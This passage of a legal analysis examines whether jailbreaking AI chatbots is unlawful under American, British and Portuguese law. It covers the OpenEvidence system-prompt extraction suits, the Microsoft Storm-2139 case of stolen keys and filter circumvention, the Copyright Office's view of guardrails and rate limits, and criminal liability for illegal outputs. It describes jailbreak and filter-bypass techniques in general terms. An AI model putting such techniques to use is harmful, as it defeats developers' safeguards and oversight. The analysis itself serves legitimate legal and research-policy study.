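OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that a co-founder of Pathway who lived in Canada registered for an account in September 2024 using the professional ID number of a medical worker in Florida. The number was valuable because verified professionals had unlimited use of the full product, while the public could ask only two questions a week of a version trained on less data. In November, he allegedly entered dozens of prompts that disguised requests for the chatbot's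 instructions as medical questions. OpenEvidence sued under the CFAA, trade-secret law and Section 1201, and for breach of contract and unfair competition.

OpenEvidence agreed that companies may test one another's products. It compared ordinary testing to a soda maker buying a rival's drink to taste it, and prompt injection to sneaking into the rival's premises for the recipe. When it later sued Doximity, its lawyer Stephen Broome said the legal principles were not new, even if the technical facts were. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* quotes him as saying it was well established that the CFAA protects underlying computer code.

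Pathway Medical replied in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) that the whole affair was a single 15-minute chat that had produced nothing. It said the chatbot had answered with variations on a statement that the question was outside its scope. Pathway also said that its co-founder was a licensed doctor in Canada who had used his real name and had no American ID number to enter, and that an OpenEvidence engineer had posed as a doctor to get an account with Pathway.

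Pathway made three arguments against the CFAA claim. The first was that OpenEvidence ran a public website, and the Ninth Circuit had held in hiQ's case that public websites have no gate. This is a good defense for someone who used the two free questions, but a weaker one for someone who used the full product. The full product had a gate, though not a very secure one, because OpenEvidence asked for an ID number before letting people in.

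Pathway also argued that it had not obtained any information. That is a strong answer to a claim about stolen secrets, but the CFAA covers any information obtained from a protected computer, secret or not. A prosecutor could also charge an attempt. The defense would not help a user whose jailbreak succeeded, because that user obtained the model's answer.

The third argument matters most to researchers. OpenEvidence said it had spent well over $5,000 investigating and blocking accounts linked to Pathway. Pathway said these costs did not count, citing the passage in *Van Buren* where the Supreme Court wrote that damage and loss concern "technological harms" such as corrupted files. But the statute expressly includes the cost of "responding to an offense", and the Ninth Circuit counted staff time spent on an investigation in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, its 2016 decision on website terms. The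 *Van Buren* passage was part of an argument about the meaning of authorization, so another court could reasonably decline to treat it as a ruling on loss. Almost any large AI company could reach $5,000 after learning of a serious jailbreak if staff time counts, but most would struggle to sue under the CFAA if it doesn't.

None of the three suits reached trial. Doximity announced in August 2025 that it was buying Pathway, and in October OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit but kept the right to sue again. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity. A week later, OpenEvidence told a California court that it had settled with Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

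The Doximity suit lasted another year and became more hostile. Doximity asked the judge to dismiss it in September 2025. By November, two rivals were accusing OpenEvidence of using the courts for a campaign of "deceit, harassment and defamation", according to Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025). Hughes (2026) reported on October 20 that the two companies had settled, in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*. Neither the dropped suit nor the two settlements gives other courts a precedent on whether a prompt can violate the CFAA.

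### Coming back after a ban

Another allegation in the Pathway suit bears on variant B. In December 2024, OpenEvidence's lawyers sent Pathway a letter demanding that it stop. Pathway then allegedly used the chatbot once more, while OpenEvidence was still installing blocks against it.

In *Power Ventures*, a company that gathered its users' social media contacts in one place kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter from it, and switched to other internet addresses when Facebook blocked the one it was using. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking Facebook's terms was not enough for liability, but that ignoring the letter was, because Facebook had by then explicitly withdrawn permission.

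A suspended student who opens a new account has done something similar. The student's best argument is that the company closed one account but did not ban the student, and that anyone can sign up. This argument would be stronger against OpenAI or Google than against Anthropic, whose terms forbid banned users from returning. If the company had written to the student by name and withdrawn all permission to use its services, the argument would mostly fail. The Perplexity decision would not help the student either. Amazon had also told Perplexity to stay out, but Perplexity won because the court found that Perplexity itself had not entered Amazon's computers.

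Variant B is therefore a plausible CFAA case, but the jailbreak is almost irrelevant, because the student would run the same risk by returning to ask a harmless question.

### Microsoft and the stolen keys

Variant C is the easiest of the three, as a Microsoft lawsuit illustrates. In December 2024, the company sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had taken access keys from paying customers of Azure, its cloud service, and built software that let others use those keys to generate images with OpenAI's DALL-E model. The software also tried to interfere with Azure's content filters. According to Microsoft, people used the software to make harmful pictures, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft later called the group behind the scheme Storm-2139.

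Microsoft brought claims under the CFAA, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and federal racketeering law, among others. The court allowed it to seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 the company amended its complaint to name four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer the matter to criminal investigators.

The CFAA claim is strong because an access key works like a password, and a person who uses a stolen one gets in without the owner's permission. Microsoft could win on that basis without a ruling on whether a content filter counts as a barrier to access. Other parts of the statute also fit. They make it a crime to traffic in passwords or similar information with intent to defraud, or to obtain by fraud more than $5,000 worth of computer use in a year.

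For the same reason, Microsoft's early success is weak evidence of how courts would treat ordinary jailbreaking. Defendants in suits against anonymous groups abroad also tend not to appear, so nobody argues their side.

The student in variant C has the same basic problem on a much smaller scale. The CFAA has no exception for research, and its only exemption for investigations covers law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The student might also have run up a bill for the key's owner, and variant A has no comparable victim.

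### When federal prosecutors hold back

Since May 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. The researcher must work in a way designed to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make the kind of product tested, or the people who use it, safer. Claiming to be a researcher is not enough if, for example, the person is looking for flaws in order to extort money from the owner.

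This wording fits some AI tests better than others. A prompt that gets a model to write working malware or leak another customer's data exposes a weakness in a safety system. It is less obvious that a chatbot has a "security flaw" if it gives racist hiring advice or encourages someone to starve themselves. A researcher who had to bypass a guardrail to get such a response could argue that the guardrail itself was vulnerable. That argument is harder to make if the researcher simply asked, but a researcher who bypassed nothing would hardly need the policy.

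The same policy also protects users who are not researchers. Prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorized access just for breaking a contract or terms of service. That charge requires a computer divided into areas by code or configuration, which again raises the question of what the areas of a model are. Prosecutors also may not argue that a breach of terms automatically ended a user's permission, but they may treat the user as unauthorized once the owner has expressly revoked permission, for instance in a clear written demand to stop.

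This should reassure the student in variant A. In variant B, a clear written ban would remove the second protection, and the student would have to rely on having done good-faith research. In variant C, a prosecutor could argue that taking another person's key is not a way of avoiding harm, whatever the student meant to do with it.

The Justice Department's policy governs how federal prosecutors use their discretion and does not change the statute, so a private company can still sue under the CFAA and ask a judge to apply the law as written. State prosecutors can use their own computer-crime laws, and Cooley notes that California's defines access more broadly than the CFAA does. The department can also change its policy at any time. In a March 2024 paper described by Albert and colleagues, twenty-three AI experts asked for legal protection for good-faith testing, partly because of this uncertainty.

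### Britain and Portugal

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is harsher in some ways. A person commits an offense by making a computer perform any function with intent to access a program or data, if the person knows the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years. Using a program counts as access, and access is unauthorized unless the owner has consented to access "of the kind in question".

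These words could cover a jailbreak more easily than the American ones. A prosecutor would not have to find a closed area inside the model. It might be enough that the student used the model in a way the developer had not consented to, and knew this from reading the terms. The defense would answer that typing prompts is the kind of access the developer sells.

British courts have given some support to both sides. In 1997, in a case much like Van Buren's, the High Court held that two police officers had not committed the offense by having the national police computer searched for private reasons. Two years later, the House of Lords considered the case of an American Express employee who had opened customer accounts outside her assigned work and passed on details that others used for fraud. It held that permission to see some customers' data did not extend to other data of the same kind. That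 case was about which records she could open, so it does not settle whether someone with permission to use a program commits the offense by misusing it.

The Act has no defense for good-faith research, and British security companies have complained about this for years. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defense for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within certain safeguards. Such a defense would protect researchers more than the American policy does, because a defendant could rely on it in court.

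Portugal amended its cybercrime law that same month to exempt people who break into systems only to find vulnerabilities and improve security by reporting them. They must do no more than the test requires and seek no financial gain beyond their normal pay. They must immediately report what they find to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authority. Within ten days of the fix, they must delete any data they obtained. The exemption does not cover tests that use stolen passwords, phishing or social engineering (tricking people into giving up access).

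Variant C would fail the Portuguese statute's conditions because it involves stolen credentials. Variant A looks much better, provided the student reported the prompt to the authority as well as to the developer. A hostile prosecutor might call jailbreaking social engineering, since many jailbreaks use the flattery and false pretexts that work on people, but the argument seems strained because a chatbot is not a person. The larger limit is that the statute protects only against prosecution in Portugal. An American company could still close the account of a student in Lisbon who met every condition, or bring a CFAA claim in California.

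## Whether guardrails count as digital locks under copyright law

An AI company that cannot show unauthorized access might still try copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998 with digital piracy in mind, makes it illegal to bypass a digital lock on a copyrighted work. OpenEvidence made this claim against Pathway, but no judge ruled on it. The fullest official discussion of jailbreaking under this law is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). The office rejected a request to protect AI researchers, mainly because it thought they probably did not need protection.

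### What the law bans

Ordinary copyright law deals with copying. *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), a law-firm guide, explains that the DMCA can raise the separate question of whether someone bypassed a measure that controls access. Without an exemption, a teacher who breaks a DVD's encryption to show a class thirty seconds of a film violates Section 1201, even if showing the clip is legal.

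To "circumvent" a lock means to unscramble or decrypt a work, or to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" a technological measure, without the copyright owner's authority. The measure must also be one that "effectively controls access to a work", which means that in its ordinary operation a person has to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to get access. A password easily fits this definition because the user has to enter it to open the website. The lock does not have to be strong, and courts have applied Section 1201 to the DVD encryption that a Norwegian teenager helped to break in 1999.

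A company suing under Section 1201 can choose fixed damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. It would not have to prove a loss, and proving one is the hardest part of suing a jailbreaker for breach of contract. If every prompt counted as an act, a student who ran a 5,000-prompt experiment would owe between $1 million and $12.5 million. Willfully bypassing a digital lock for financial gain is also a crime, and a separate part of the law bans making or distributing tools for breaking locks.

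Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can lift the ban on circumvention for particular classes of works, but not the ban on circumvention tools. The Librarian acts on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office and must consult the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications and internet policy agency. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban is more likely than not to hinder lawful uses of the works over the next three years, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024). The Register also weighs factors such as the effects on research and on the market for the works. The first round, in 2000, produced two exemptions, and in 2024 the Register recommended more than two dozen.

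### The work and the lock in a chatbot

Several of these exemptions cover the older kind of jailbreaking, on devices such as phones and smart TVs. The copyrighted work is the device's operating system, and the lock is whatever stops the owner from accessing it. Both are much harder to identify when someone types a prompt into a chatbot.

The model is the most obvious candidate for the copyrighted work that guardrails might lock, but courts have not settled whether copyright protects a model's weights. A person who jailbreaks ChatGPT also doesn't receive the weights. They send a prompt to OpenAI's servers and get text back, like any other customer. Copyright probably protects some of the programs around the model, such as the chat interface and the filters, but a jailbreaker uses those programs in the same way as everyone else.

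The model's answer is unlikely to be the copyrighted work that a guardrail protects either. American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, so newly generated instructions for attacking a server would usually have no copyright. A jailbreak might get a model to recite a copyrighted novel, but the guardrail would count as a lock on the novel only if it worked with the authority of the copyright owner, who probably had no part in designing it.

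A system prompt is the most plausible copyrighted work for a guardrail to protect, because people usually write it. If a company trains its model to keep the prompt secret, a user who extracts it has at least reached text the company was withholding. That was OpenEvidence's situation, but someone who asks a model how to write malware reaches no such text.

### Jonathan Weiss's petition

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for an exemption that would let people bypass access controls on generative AI models "solely for the purpose of researching biases". He did not propose specific wording or take part in the hearings, so others made most of the arguments for the exemption.

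Three organizations filed comments supporting the petition and asking to broaden it: HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programs; the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that campaigns for legal protection of security research; and the policy firm OpenPolicy. They argued that researchers also needed to test for other harmful output, such as sexual images and copies of protected works. The council first called this "alignment" research but later adopted "trustworthiness," which a group of academics including Shayne Longpre preferred as a more common and broader term. Weiss endorsed the wider request.

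The academics said researchers often had to get past guardrails to test a model's safety. They feared losing the accounts on which their other work depended, and said possible liability under Section 1201 made this fear worse. In April 2024 John Lynch, the head of the Justice Department's computer-crime section, wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI. Senator Mark Warner sent a similar letter in May. The NTIA went further that September and recommended an exemption.

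The opponents were an association of app developers, the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners called Joint Creators II. No AI developer opposed the petition under its own name. The disc organizations worried that an exemption for "AI" would cover disc players, because manufacturers were starting to put AI in them. A lawyer for Joint Creators II said the proposed wording could apply to "any computer under the sun".

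The opponents' stronger objection was that the supporters had not identified a digital lock. Joint Creators II wrote that the petition did not specify which technical measures protected AI models or how researchers would get around them. The disc organizations added that bypassing a guardrail does not give a user any more access to the copyrighted work. In their view, the real obstacle was the companies' terms of use, which the Copyright Office has no power to waive.

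The supporters replied with three examples of locks: account requirements, limits on how quickly a user can send prompts, and guardrails.

### Why the Register said no

Shira Perlmutter, then the Register of Copyrights, published her recommendation in October 2024. She agreed with the researchers that copyright probably protected at least some of the programs in an AI system, and that their research was valuable and likely lawful. If the research involved any copying, she thought every fair use factor would favor them. She recommended against the exemption they wanted because she did not think Section 1201 was the obstacle to their research.

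Perlmutter accepted that a login system is a classic digital lock, and that hacking one could violate Section 1201. But the researchers had described signing up again after a ban, or borrowing a colleague's account. Most district courts that have considered the question have held that entering a valid password is not circumvention, even if the person had no right to use it, because the password works as intended. Perlmutter found that the conduct the researchers described fell outside Section 1201, but added that she was not endorsing it.

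Perlmutter found the question easier for rate limits, which restrict how quickly a user can send prompts. A lock under the statute requires a person to supply something, such as a password, while a rate limit only requires the person to wait before sending more prompts. The researchers mentioned making a script wait longer after each error message. Perlmutter pointed out that this is closer to obeying the limit than breaking it, and that OpenAI's documentation explains how to do it. The researchers also mentioned switching IP addresses, which she thought was probably not circumvention either.

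The guardrails she considered were filters outside the model, hidden instructions added to the user's prompt, and training to refuse. None of them requires the user to enter a password or code to receive an answer, and almost any prompt gets through. The line between permitted and forbidden requests is also unclear. One study found that OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content even when nobody was attacking them.

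Even if guardrails were digital locks, Perlmutter doubted that a jailbreak prompt would circumvent them. She saw no evidence that the system handled it differently from other prompts. The filter checks it and the model processes it, but the result is one the company did not want. She compared this to a breach of the terms of service, because the consequences depend on how the company interprets its own rules.

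This reasoning is persuasive, but some of it has aged better than the rest. Anthropic's newer classifiers block a class of requests far more reliably than the filters in the studies Perlmutter read, and a company could argue that approval under a verification program now works like a key. Her doubts about whether a user ever gains access to a copyrighted work have held up better, although she left that question open. Even a perfect filter on instructions for making explosives would not control access to a copyrighted work unless the instructions came from one.

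Perlmutter then considered whether Section 1201 caused the harm, which required supporters to show that researchers could do their work if the law did not exist. She found that removing the law would not be enough, because a company that objects to a test can suspend the account regardless of copyright law. The researchers' own evidence supported her. Longpre and his colleagues had written that legal protection would not stop companies from suspending accounts. A study of jailbreak prompts had left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main experiments partly because Baidu, its developer, suspended accounts after repeated attempts. Reid Southen, the artist whom Midjourney banned, had opened new accounts and finished his project, and Perlmutter found no sign that Midjourney had threatened him under Section 1201.

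No one gave an example of research that Section 1201 had stopped. Perlmutter said supporters did not necessarily need an example, but that the lack of one mattered because a lawsuit seemed so unlikely to succeed. That is a little hard on the researchers, who had no official view to rely on until she wrote hers. Abandoned projects also leave little evidence. The NTIA was more willing to believe academics who said the law discouraged them.

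The supporters' proposed wording would not have helped much anyway. It required tests to be done on a lawfully acquired device or with the permission of the system's owner or operator, which would exclude a researcher using ChatGPT against OpenAI's wishes. The NTIA suggested dropping this condition, but Perlmutter had serious reservations about approving research on other people's servers, partly because running thousands of prompts costs the company money.

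She also worried that an exemption could imply that anyone it didn't cover was breaking the law. A hobbyist who jailbreaks a chatbot for fun would not qualify as a good-faith researcher, so a company could argue that the hobbyist needed an exemption and didn't have one.

### A denial that supporters welcomed

IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported the outcome as a defeat, which it formally was. In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which runs the Hacking Policy Council, called the reasoning "actually good news", saying the office had made clear that using jailbreak prompts or creating new accounts does not by itself violate Section 1201. The office's interpretation has no expiry date and applies to anyone who prompts a model, whereas an exemption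 would have covered only researchers and expired after three years unless renewed.

Perlmutter's opinion does not bind courts. The Librarian adopted her recommendation, but the Librarian's power is to grant exemptions, not to decide what the statute means for everyone else. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in June 2024, federal judges have had to interpret statutes for themselves and may treat an agency's view only as guidance. Perlmutter's opinion should still carry some weight because it is detailed and comes from the office that knows this law best. But she wrote repeatedly that her conclusions rested on the evidence in front of her, some of which she called thin, and an AI company could bring better evidence about how its guardrails work.

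A later ruling supports the same conclusion. In December 2025 Judge Stein, who is also hearing the New York Times case, dismissed a Section 1201 claim against OpenAI by the publisher Ziff Davis. Ziff Davis had complained that OpenAI ignored its robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors which pages to leave alone. Stein compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. A guardrail does more than a sign because it can withhold an answer, so the ruling helps jailbreakers but doesn't settle whether guardrails count as digital locks.

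Extracting a system prompt is legally the riskiest of the common techniques. The NTIA agreed with Perlmutter about accounts and rate limits, but it thought that using a jailbreak prompt to get a model's hidden instructions would be circumvention. Perlmutter disagreed, but a plaintiff with a valuable system prompt could cite the NTIA's view.

Perlmutter was also less sure about prompts that end in a string of seemingly random characters, which researchers generate by computer to defeat a model's training. She called this the example closest to traditional circumvention, though she doubted that it bypassed the training any more than a cleverly worded request does. Her reasoning would apply less to software that switches off a filter, because such software deactivates the measure directly. The conduct Microsoft alleges against the Storm-2139 group is closer to this than to ordinary prompting.

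A user can also weaken a model's refusals by training it further on new examples. Perlmutter thought a legal claim over this would face several problems, since studies had found that even harmless extra training can accidentally weaken refusals. But she limited her analysis to systems that companies host online, so it offers little guidance on a model inside a car or a phone, where a researcher may have to break encryption to reach it.

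### The exemption for security research

An existing exemption lets people break digital locks on computer programs for good-faith security research. The Justice Department's policy on CFAA charges takes its definition of that research from the exemption, so a biased answer may not count as a "security flaw or vulnerability" under either.

The Hacking Policy Council gave the example of manipulating a model into racial or gender discrimination. In that case, nobody has broken into anything or stolen data, and the model may be working as its developer built it to. The NTIA argued that biased or infringing output could itself count as a security flaw, and asked Perlmutter to interpret the existing exemption that way if she refused to create a new one. She declined because nobody had formally petitioned to expand the exemption, she was not sure the evidence would have justified expanding it,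 and it applies only to lawfully acquired devices or to tests that the system's owner or operator has authorized.

That last condition means the exemption gives little protection to anyone who tests a hosted chatbot without permission, even if the test is clearly for security. The difference between security testing and bias testing matters more for products that people own. Suppose a researcher buys a smart speaker and breaks the encryption on its software to examine the AI model inside. The exemption should cover a search for a flaw that lets strangers listen in, but it may not cover a test of whether the speaker understands women less well than men, even though the researcher breaks the same encryption for both.

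### The 2027 rulemaking

The next round of exemptions is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) gives August 24, 2026, as the deadline for petitions. On October 28 the office sorted the requests that need a full review into ten classes. Supporters' comments are due on December 7, opponents' in February 2027 and replies in March. The new exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

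There is no confirmed petition on AI testing. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) names six of the ten classes, which cover captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair. One of the other four could concern AI. If none does, researchers will have to wait until the round after this one for their own exemption, unless Congress acts first. The NTIA has said that the triennial process may not give the Copyright Office enough authority to fix some of Section 1201's problems.

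According to Gayed, the office intends to recommend renewing the security-research exemption unchanged, so the doubt about bias testing would continue until 2030. The office also confirmed that another exemption lets academic researchers at nonprofit institutions break locks on copyrighted works, within limits, to compile training data for AI models. A scholar may therefore have clearer permission to unlock e-books to train a model than to test a commercial model for bias.

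### The student and the lock

In variant A, the student probably hasn't violated Section 1201. The student used a valid account and typed prompts that the system processed like any others. The answers, which were about attacking software, were not the company's copyrighted work. A company could still file a claim and ask for fixed damages, which might frighten a student into settling, but to win it would have to persuade a judge that Perlmutter was wrong on several points.

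Variant B is hardly worse, because both Perlmutter and the NTIA thought that opening a second account was not circumvention.

Even variant C may fall outside Section 1201. In a 2004 case in New York, I.M.S. accused a competitor of entering its online service with someone else's password. The judge dismissed the Section 1201 claim because the password had worked as intended, but let the CFAA claim go ahead. In 2010, a federal court in northern California, where several large AI companies are based, ruled the opposite way on borrowed passwords, so a student with a stolen key could not count on winning there. If the student had hacked an account system to get the key, Perlmutter's reasoning would offer no protection.

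Publishing a paper that describes the prompt should add little risk in variant A. Releasing a program that jailbreaks the model automatically is riskier, because no exemption would protect the student from the ban on distributing tools. The company would still have to prove that its guardrail was a lock on a copyrighted work.

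## When the output itself is illegal

Some criminal laws apply to what a model produced, however the person got it, whereas contract, hacking and copyright law mostly concern how the person used the model. Under these criminal laws, good faith may be no defense. The developer's permission doesn't help, because a company cannot authorize a customer to commit a crime.

### Images of children in American law

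Two federal statutes cover sexual images of children. The main child pornography statute bans knowingly receiving, distributing or possessing them. Its definition includes photographs of real abuse, images altered to show an identifiable child, and computer-generated images indistinguishable from photographs. The second statute, Section 1466A of the federal criminal code, covers obscene images of children, including drawings and cartoons, and prosecutors do not have to prove that the child exists. Receiving a single image carries five to twenty years in prison under either law, as does producing one under Section 1466A.

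"Knowingly" means the defendant knew what the image showed. It does not require sexual interest or a wish to harm anyone. A tester who asks an image generator for such a picture and gets it therefore meets the requirement, whatever the reason. Both statutes also punish attempts, so a prosecutor could in theory charge a tester whose prompt the model refused.

The statutes provide one narrow defense to a charge of possession. It covers a person who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police without showing anyone else. It would help a researcher who got an illegal image by accident while testing for something else. It does not apply to producing or receiving an image, so it is little use to someone who deliberately prompted for one.

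The First Amendment limits these laws when the child is fictional. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that the government cannot punish a person merely for having obscene material at home. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), it struck down a ban on virtual images made without real children. In August 2026, the federal appeals court in Chicago relied on both in the case of Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man accused of using the image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of children. The court held that Section 1466A is unconstitutional as applied to obscene virtual images that Anderegg kept at home, according to LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). One judge agreed that precedent required this result but wanted more guidance from the Supreme Court now that the technology had changed, according to Mealey's *7th Circuit* (2026). The Daily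 Wire's *You Can't Be Charged for Possessing AI Child Porn, Court Rules* reported that Anderegg still faces charges of producing and distributing the images and of sending some to a 15-year-old boy.

This probably gives a jailbreaker very little protection. Someone who prompts a hosted model gets a company's server to make an image and send it over the internet, which looks like production and receipt. In 2025, another appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge from a man convicted of receiving obscene anime images. The court said, in an opinion reproduced in Hall Approved's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, that the First Amendment does not protect obscene images whether the children are real or fictional. A university laboratory is also not a home. A tester can't know beforehand that a generated child will be fictional, since a model trained on photographs may produce a recognizable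 face.

### Testers without a defense

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, has explained what this means for AI companies. *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* (Pfefferkorn, 2024) covers the law on computer-generated images and the constitutional limits on prosecuting people over them. Later Stanford research recommended that Congress let technology companies test their models for child sexual abuse material without fear of prosecution, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

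Pfefferkorn repeated the proposal in a New York Times op-ed in January 2026, after xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexual images of people without their consent. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* says that current laws neither adequately protect well-meaning testers nor correctly distinguish them from malicious users, which scares companies away from testing. Pfefferkorn compared AI testers to the security researchers whom the Justice Department began to protect in 2022 and, according to Newser's summary, complained that this protection came only after major Russian hacks. The 2022 policy does not protect AI testers here because it covers only charges under the CFAA.

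Perversely, companies can test their models thoroughly for minor problems such as rude jokes, but not for some of the worst material a model can make, because that material is itself illegal. Offenders will ignore the law and find out by trying whether a model can make it.

A federal safe harbor would carry serious risks, though. Anyone caught with such images could claim to have been testing a model, and the images might show a real child's face or leak out of the lab. Registering testers in advance would address the first problem fairly well, and strict storage rules would reduce the second. A federal safe harbor would also have to address state law, because most states have their own criminal laws on these images. A prosecutor seems unlikely to charge a company's safety team for an honest test, but the team's lawyer can't rely on that when the minimum sentence is five years.

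In July 2025, Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim proposed a related bill that would encourage AI developers to find and remove known abuse images from their training data. Pfefferkorn, by contrast, wants to protect the people who check a model's outputs.

### Britain's authorized testers

Britain is further along, partly because its law is stricter. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, points out that Britain has no real counterpart to the constitutional protection Anderegg relied on. A person charged with possessing an indecent image of a child can plead a legitimate reason, but there is no such general defense to the more serious offense of making one. In November 2025 a Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, told the House of Lords that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing" (Parallel Parliament,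 *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

The government had proposed its solution two weeks earlier, as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. The bill already contained a power to authorize tests of software built to make child abuse images. The amendment extended that power to ordinary AI models, and to tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that gets abuse images removed from the internet, as likely testers.

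Under the scheme, the government approves each tester and can attach conditions, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw approval. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that a tester who broke the conditions might commit a new offense, punishable only by a fine. Parliament must approve the regulations that create the defense, but not the individual testers. A Home Office letter to the Scottish Parliament (Jones, 2026, *Crime and Policing Bill*) called the defense "narrow and voluntary", so no company has to take part.

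The bill became law on April 29, 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The power to create the defense has been in force since June 29 under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), but the government still has to make the regulations, and there was no sign of any by early December 2026. Until it makes them and authorizes someone, British testers are in the same legal position as before.

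Few researchers are likely to qualify even then. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK AI Security Institute expects the government to authorize "a small number of organisations". The institute and the Home Office are consulting experts on rules to prevent leaks, limit the tests and protect researchers' wellbeing. This is a sensible way to handle dangerous material, and choosing testers in advance avoids having to judge their motives afterwards. Independent academics would be excluded unless they worked with an approved organization. The institute also accepts that tests before release cannot fully prevent misuse, particularly of models that people download and run themselves.

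The same Act creates new risks for people who write jailbreaks. Since June 29, making or supplying a "thing" for creating fake intimate images of a person has been an offense in England and Wales, punishable by up to three years in prison. The Act defines "thing" to include "information in electronic form". A prompt written to make an image model undress people in photographs could fit this definition, and posting it online could count as supplying it. Parliament was probably thinking of "nudify" apps. A person who took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent has a defense. The offense is not on the list of those the testing defense can cover, although ministers can add to the list. A similar offense for child abuse image generators, punishable by up to five years, is on the list but was not yet in force in August.

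### Bomb instructions and malicious code

American law treats dangerous text differently. Owning a bomb recipe or a computer virus is generally legal, and criminal liability depends on what the person does or intends to do with it.

| Output | What federal law forbids | What the prosecutor must prove about the defendant's state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Child pornography | Receiving, distributing or possessing it | Knowledge of what the image shows |
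| Obscene images of fictional children | Producing, receiving, distributing or possessing them, subject to the Anderegg ruling on possession at home | Knowledge of what the image shows |
| Instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction | Teaching the methods or distributing the information | Intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence, or knowledge that the recipient plans to |
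| Malicious code | Transmitting it and so damaging a computer | Knowledge of the transmission, and intent to cause damage without authorization |
| Secret nuclear weapons data | Communicating it | Intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or reason to believe the data will have that effect |

The explosives law dates from 1999 and carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison. It applies to the person who gives the instructions, so a jailbreaker who only reads the model's answer has not broken it. A jailbreaker who forwards the answer to a friend, knowing that the friend intends to blow up a courthouse, has broken the law even if the jailbreaker hopes the friend will fail.

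For malicious code, the offense is intentional damage under the CFAA. A student who gets a model to write a working exploit and leaves it on a laptop has damaged nothing. By contrast, Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who stopped the WannaCry attack in 2017, pleaded guilty in 2019 to helping create and sell malware years before. He was in trouble because he had written it for criminals to use, and a student who gave a jailbroken model's exploits to a criminal would face the same trouble.

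Nuclear weapons are unusual because a person can break the law on secret nuclear data without wanting to hurt anyone, if they had reason to believe the data would be used to hurt people. The statute's definition of this data isn't limited to documents the government has written, so a prosecutor could argue that it covers a design produced by a model. A researcher who got a plausible warhead design out of a chatbot should call a lawyer before telling anyone else about it.

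The law here can also vary by country. Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offense merely to record or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to view it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. A reasonable excuse is a defense, and since 2019 the Act has expressly counted academic research as one. A student in London who jailbreaks a model to get bomb instructions would therefore need a reasonable excuse, unlike a student in Boston, and a hobbyist in London might not have one.

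### Asking, receiving and publishing

The First Amendment is one reason American law depends so heavily on intent. A prompt is speech, and asking how a bomb works doesn't fall into any of the narrow categories of speech that the government can punish. Requests to obtain child pornography, however, have no constitutional protection, as the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Williams* (2008). A lawful prompt can still be used as evidence if the person who typed it later builds the bomb.

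The Supreme Court has also recognized a right to receive information, and *Stanley* rests partly on it. Courts have not settled whether that right covers a chatbot's answers. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in a Florida suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive it. The better view is probably that readers still have an interest in receiving a text when a machine wrote it. It would be hard to justify letting a government ban people from reading AI answers about explosives while leaving the same facts in the library.

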